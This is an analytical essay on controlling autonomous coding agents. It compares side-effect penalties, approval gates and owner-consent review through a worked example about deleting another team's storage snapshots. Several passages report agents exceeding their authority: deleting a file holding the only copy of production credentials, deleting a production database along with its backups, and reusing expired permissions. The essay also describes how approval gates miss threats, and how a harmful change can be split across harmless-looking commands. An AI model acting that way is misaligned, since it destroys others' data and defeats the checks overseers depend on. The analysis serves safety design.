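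A gate does not improve the agent's original plan. If the agent compresses its files whenever the reviewer refuses, the company's expected result is about 5.1 with the classifier (0.89 × 7 + 0.11 × (−10)) and −7.7 with the human reviewer. An agent that chose compression from the start would produce an expected result of 7, and even a perfect gate with this fallback could only match that.

Other tests have produced very different catch rates. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players, under time pressure, made 409,000 decisions to approve or deny an agent's commands. In the test by Ji and colleagues, Claude Code's early classifier did worst on ambiguous tasks that involved cleaning up leftover files.

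| Reviewer | Dangerous actions caught | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Testers in Anthropic's study | 13.6% | 17.3 |
| Classifier in Anthropic's study | 89% | 2.2 |
| Game players, all threats | 66.3% | 6.7 |
| Game players, obviously destructive commands | 88.3% | 2.3 |
| Early classifier, ambiguous tasks | 19.0% | 16.2 |
| Early classifier, ambiguous cleanup tasks | 7.1% | 18.6 |

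None of these rates applies directly to the storage case. About a third of the commands in the game were threats, so players were expecting them, whereas a storage engineer would rarely see one. Anthropic's test used clearly dangerous commands, but deleting old snapshots looks like routine cleanup. Whether it is dangerous depends on who owns the snapshots and whether other copies exist, and the command shows neither. Even showing the reviewer more information may not be enough. In the game, 64.7% of players approved the threat that was missed most often, a command that ran a familiar-looking script, even though the log just above the request showed the script sending data to an outside address.

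The cleanup figure may be too pessimistic because it partly reflects edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never examined. Another team's snapshots would be outside that folder, and the default rules Anthropic described in March block changes to shared resources the agent did not create.

The catch rates are also averages over many different commands. A classifier that misjudges one deletion of this kind will probably misjudge the next, so the remaining harm in this case could be close to 0 or close to 20.

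### The targeting-style review

Suppose the company's prohibited list includes deleting another team's data without its consent. The reviewer rejects the deletion before anyone estimates the risk, so the decision doesn't depend on whether the agent puts the risk at 5% or 0.5%. The agent can compress its own files, which is within its mandate and easy to undo, or it can ask the snapshots' owner for consent.

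Asking is worth 8 only if the owner agrees. If the owner refuses or doesn't answer, the agent has lost four hours and has to compress its files anyway, for a value of 7 − 2 = 5. Asking is therefore better on average only if the chance of agreement is above two-thirds. The agent also needs a time limit, because a question can wait indefinitely. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a permission request in an unattended run waits until someone opens the session and answers.

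The software that applies the list has to recognize what belongs on it. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested how well models do this on a set of invented agent actions. Adding examples and counterexamples to one-sentence rules raised one leading model's detection of hazards from 89.3% to 98.2% and cut the share of harmless actions it interrupted from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno develops a gate of this kind and so has an interest in the result, but the improvement was large and nearly every model tested showed it.

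The strongest models detected hazards about as well from examples that described kinds of operation as from examples that named commands. An entry could therefore cover saved copies of another team's data without naming every storage tool. A useful counterexample to include would be a temporary copy that the agent made an hour ago.

Stating limits can also change what the agent attempts. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on the same tasks with and without a statement of what it was allowed to do. It exceeded its authority in 17.1% of the runs without the statement and in none of the runs with it.

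However, strict limits also block useful help. When Choudhury and colleagues told their agents to edit only what their own tasks required, the agents stopped doing harmless favors as well as harmful ones. With the reviewer unavailable, the agents that needed help could almost never finish. In the storage case, a ban on touching other teams' data is less of an obstacle because the agent can still compress its own files.

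### When the list omits the snapshots

Suppose the list protects other teams' databases and documents but omits snapshots because nobody thought of them. Qu and colleagues describe a similar gap. A user asked for help tidying a folder that contained junk and an old file with the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four coding agents tested deleted that file.

In the storage case, the list doesn't block the deletion, so it goes to the verification step. The reviewer looks up who owns the snapshots, finds them listed under the other team with no permission recorded, and holds the deletion while the agent asks for permission. If the records are right, the gap in the list causes no harm.

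Now suppose the ownership label is wrong for one snapshot in ten, perhaps because the employee who made those snapshots has changed teams. The reviewer thinks they belong to the agent's team and lets the agent delete them. If wrong labels and irreplaceable data are unrelated, the expected harm is 20 × 0.1 = 2. They are probably related, though, because forgotten data is more likely to have an outdated label and less likely to have a second copy. If deleting a mislabeled snapshot has a 20% chance of destroying an only copy, the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × 400 = 8.

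Checking for another copy would catch some of these errors. Checking ownership would not have helped in the credentials example, because the file already belonged to the user. A backup can be deleted along with the original, though, so the reviewer has to check whether a copy would survive the deletion. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 case at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent that was supposed to be working on a test system deleted the company's production database and the backups on the same storage volume.

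The agent might also propose an innocent-looking cleanup script that deletes the snapshots. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for such cases that runs each command in an isolated workspace, gives a separate model a short report of what the command did, and undoes the changes if that model rejects them. When harmless-looking commands ran destructive tools, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with this system, compared with 62.7% under Claude Code's auto mode. The system blocked only 1.0% of matching commands that were safe. But it cannot undo effects outside the workspace, so developers have to cut off outside access during the trial run. A trial run could show that the script tries to reach the shared storage, but not that one of the snapshots is irreplaceable.

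### Comparing the approaches

| Criterion | Side-effect penalty | Approval of each action | Targeting-style review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen harm | Counts it if someone predicts it | Stops it if the reviewer recognizes it | Stops it if the records show who or what is at risk |
| Dependence on the agent's honesty | High if the agent estimates the harm | Low if the reviewer ignores the agent's explanations | Low if actions trigger the review and records settle the facts |
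| Delay | Very little | Seconds for software, possibly hours for a person | Seconds for most subgoals, possibly hours for an owner's consent |
| Reviewer workload | None during the task | Heavy if people review every action | A few questions about subgoals |
| Harm in many small steps | Adds up, unless designers ignore small penalties | Easy to miss if the reviewer judges each step alone | Adds up if the reviewer tracks earlier subgoals |
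| Who answers for the result | The designers who set the weight | Whoever approved the action or chose the classifier | The principal, the owner who consented and whoever maintains the list |

A penalty can in principle cover a harm that nobody listed, but agents may be poor at predicting such harms. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* gave several agents vague instructions for routine technical work. They acted almost as often when a mistake could have spread through a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would have been contained (65.5%). The models were fairly small, and larger ones may be more careful, but the result is a bad sign for any penalty that relies on the agent's own forecast.

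A judgment made outside the agent depends less on the agent's honesty. Wu and colleagues compared their system with one that shows an agent what it has changed and leaves it to undo any damage. That agent undid changes in 66 of 102 runs with a destructive tool, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. An outside reviewer still needs good evidence. When the model that approved commands had to predict their effects instead of observing them, it prevented slightly more harm but blocked 61.8% of the safe commands.

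Software review adds little delay. Wu and colleagues' system typically needed about three seconds to approve a command, and Beno's fastest models answered in under a fifth of a second. People are slower and get tired, so the number of approvals matters more when they are the reviewers. Compressing 300 files might require 300 approvals if a person reviews each action, but only one if they review each subgoal.

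If the agent deletes the snapshots in 20 batches, each batch has an expected harm of 1 and an advantage of 0.15 over compression, so deletion still scores higher only at weights below 0.15. A reviewer who sees each batch separately may let them all through. The targeting-style review could add up the harm from all the batches, but it might still miss a harm divided among several agents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could split a harmful change across harmless-looking commands, but did not test their system against this.

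If an irreplaceable snapshot is lost under a penalty, responsibility traces to the people who set the weight, who may never have heard of the team that owned it. Approval traces it to a more specific person, though that person may have spent two seconds on the decision. The review makes responsibility clearest because it separates the owner's consent from the principal's instructions and from the upkeep of the list. But the agent's company could still argue afterward that the snapshots would have expired anyway. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses a similar problem by having a contract fix the baseline for measuring side effects, so the operator cannot choose a convenient one later.

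### Combining them

The approaches work at different points in the process, so a company could use all of them. A penalty would influence what the agent proposes, the review would determine who has to consider the proposal, and a gate would enforce the resulting decision.

In the storage case, the designers would set the weight at 1 and, where possible, take the risk estimate from a separate model. If that model estimates the risk at 5%, the agent proposes compression and nobody has to review a deletion. If the estimate is too low and the agent proposes deletion, the reviewer refers the question to the snapshots' owner. The storage system blocks any deletion until it has a record of the owner's approval, regardless of the agent's own assessment of its authority.

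Some of this is already familiar practice. Vorwerck reports that before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Claude Code now has rules for actions its classifier should never approve, even at a user's request. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* recommends a similar division of labor, with the model trained to hesitate, the agent given an easy way to ask, and the operating system blocking dangerous actions if both fail.

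*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* shows the need for both restraint and enforcement. The agents' own restraint kept forbidden requests to 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked all five. In a separate set of 60 runs without a gate or a rule against the action, agents crossed the boundary in four.

An approval should also expire. If the owner agrees to let the agent delete three named snapshots, that permission should cover only those three and end with the job. *Lingering Authority* (2026) tested this by giving agents the same temporary permission with and without an expiry. Agents could reuse the old permission in all ten attempts when it had no expiry, but adding one prevented any reuse.

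After the job, the company can tell the agent how its actions affected others. When Choudhury and colleagues told agents exactly which changes had broken the absent team's service, the harmful share of favors fell to 20.7%, slightly lower than with the penalty. The agents also did more favors than before, whereas the penalty had made them do fewer. Such feedback could reduce harm without making an agent less useful, but it comes only after someone has been harmed.

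The combination could look safer than it is. Suppose the penalty prevents three-quarters of the proposed deletions, the review stops 90% of the rest, and the gate catches 89% of what gets through. If the safeguards fail independently, the expected harm is 20 × 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.11, or about 0.06. But if they all rely on the same ownership labels, and one label in ten is wrong, a mislabeled snapshot can pass every check, and the expected harm is at least 2.

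Using different evidence at each point would make shared failures less likely. The risk estimate could come from what happened after earlier deletions, and the review could use ownership records. The storage system could count the surviving copies itself and block deletion of the last one unless someone who knows what it contains approves.
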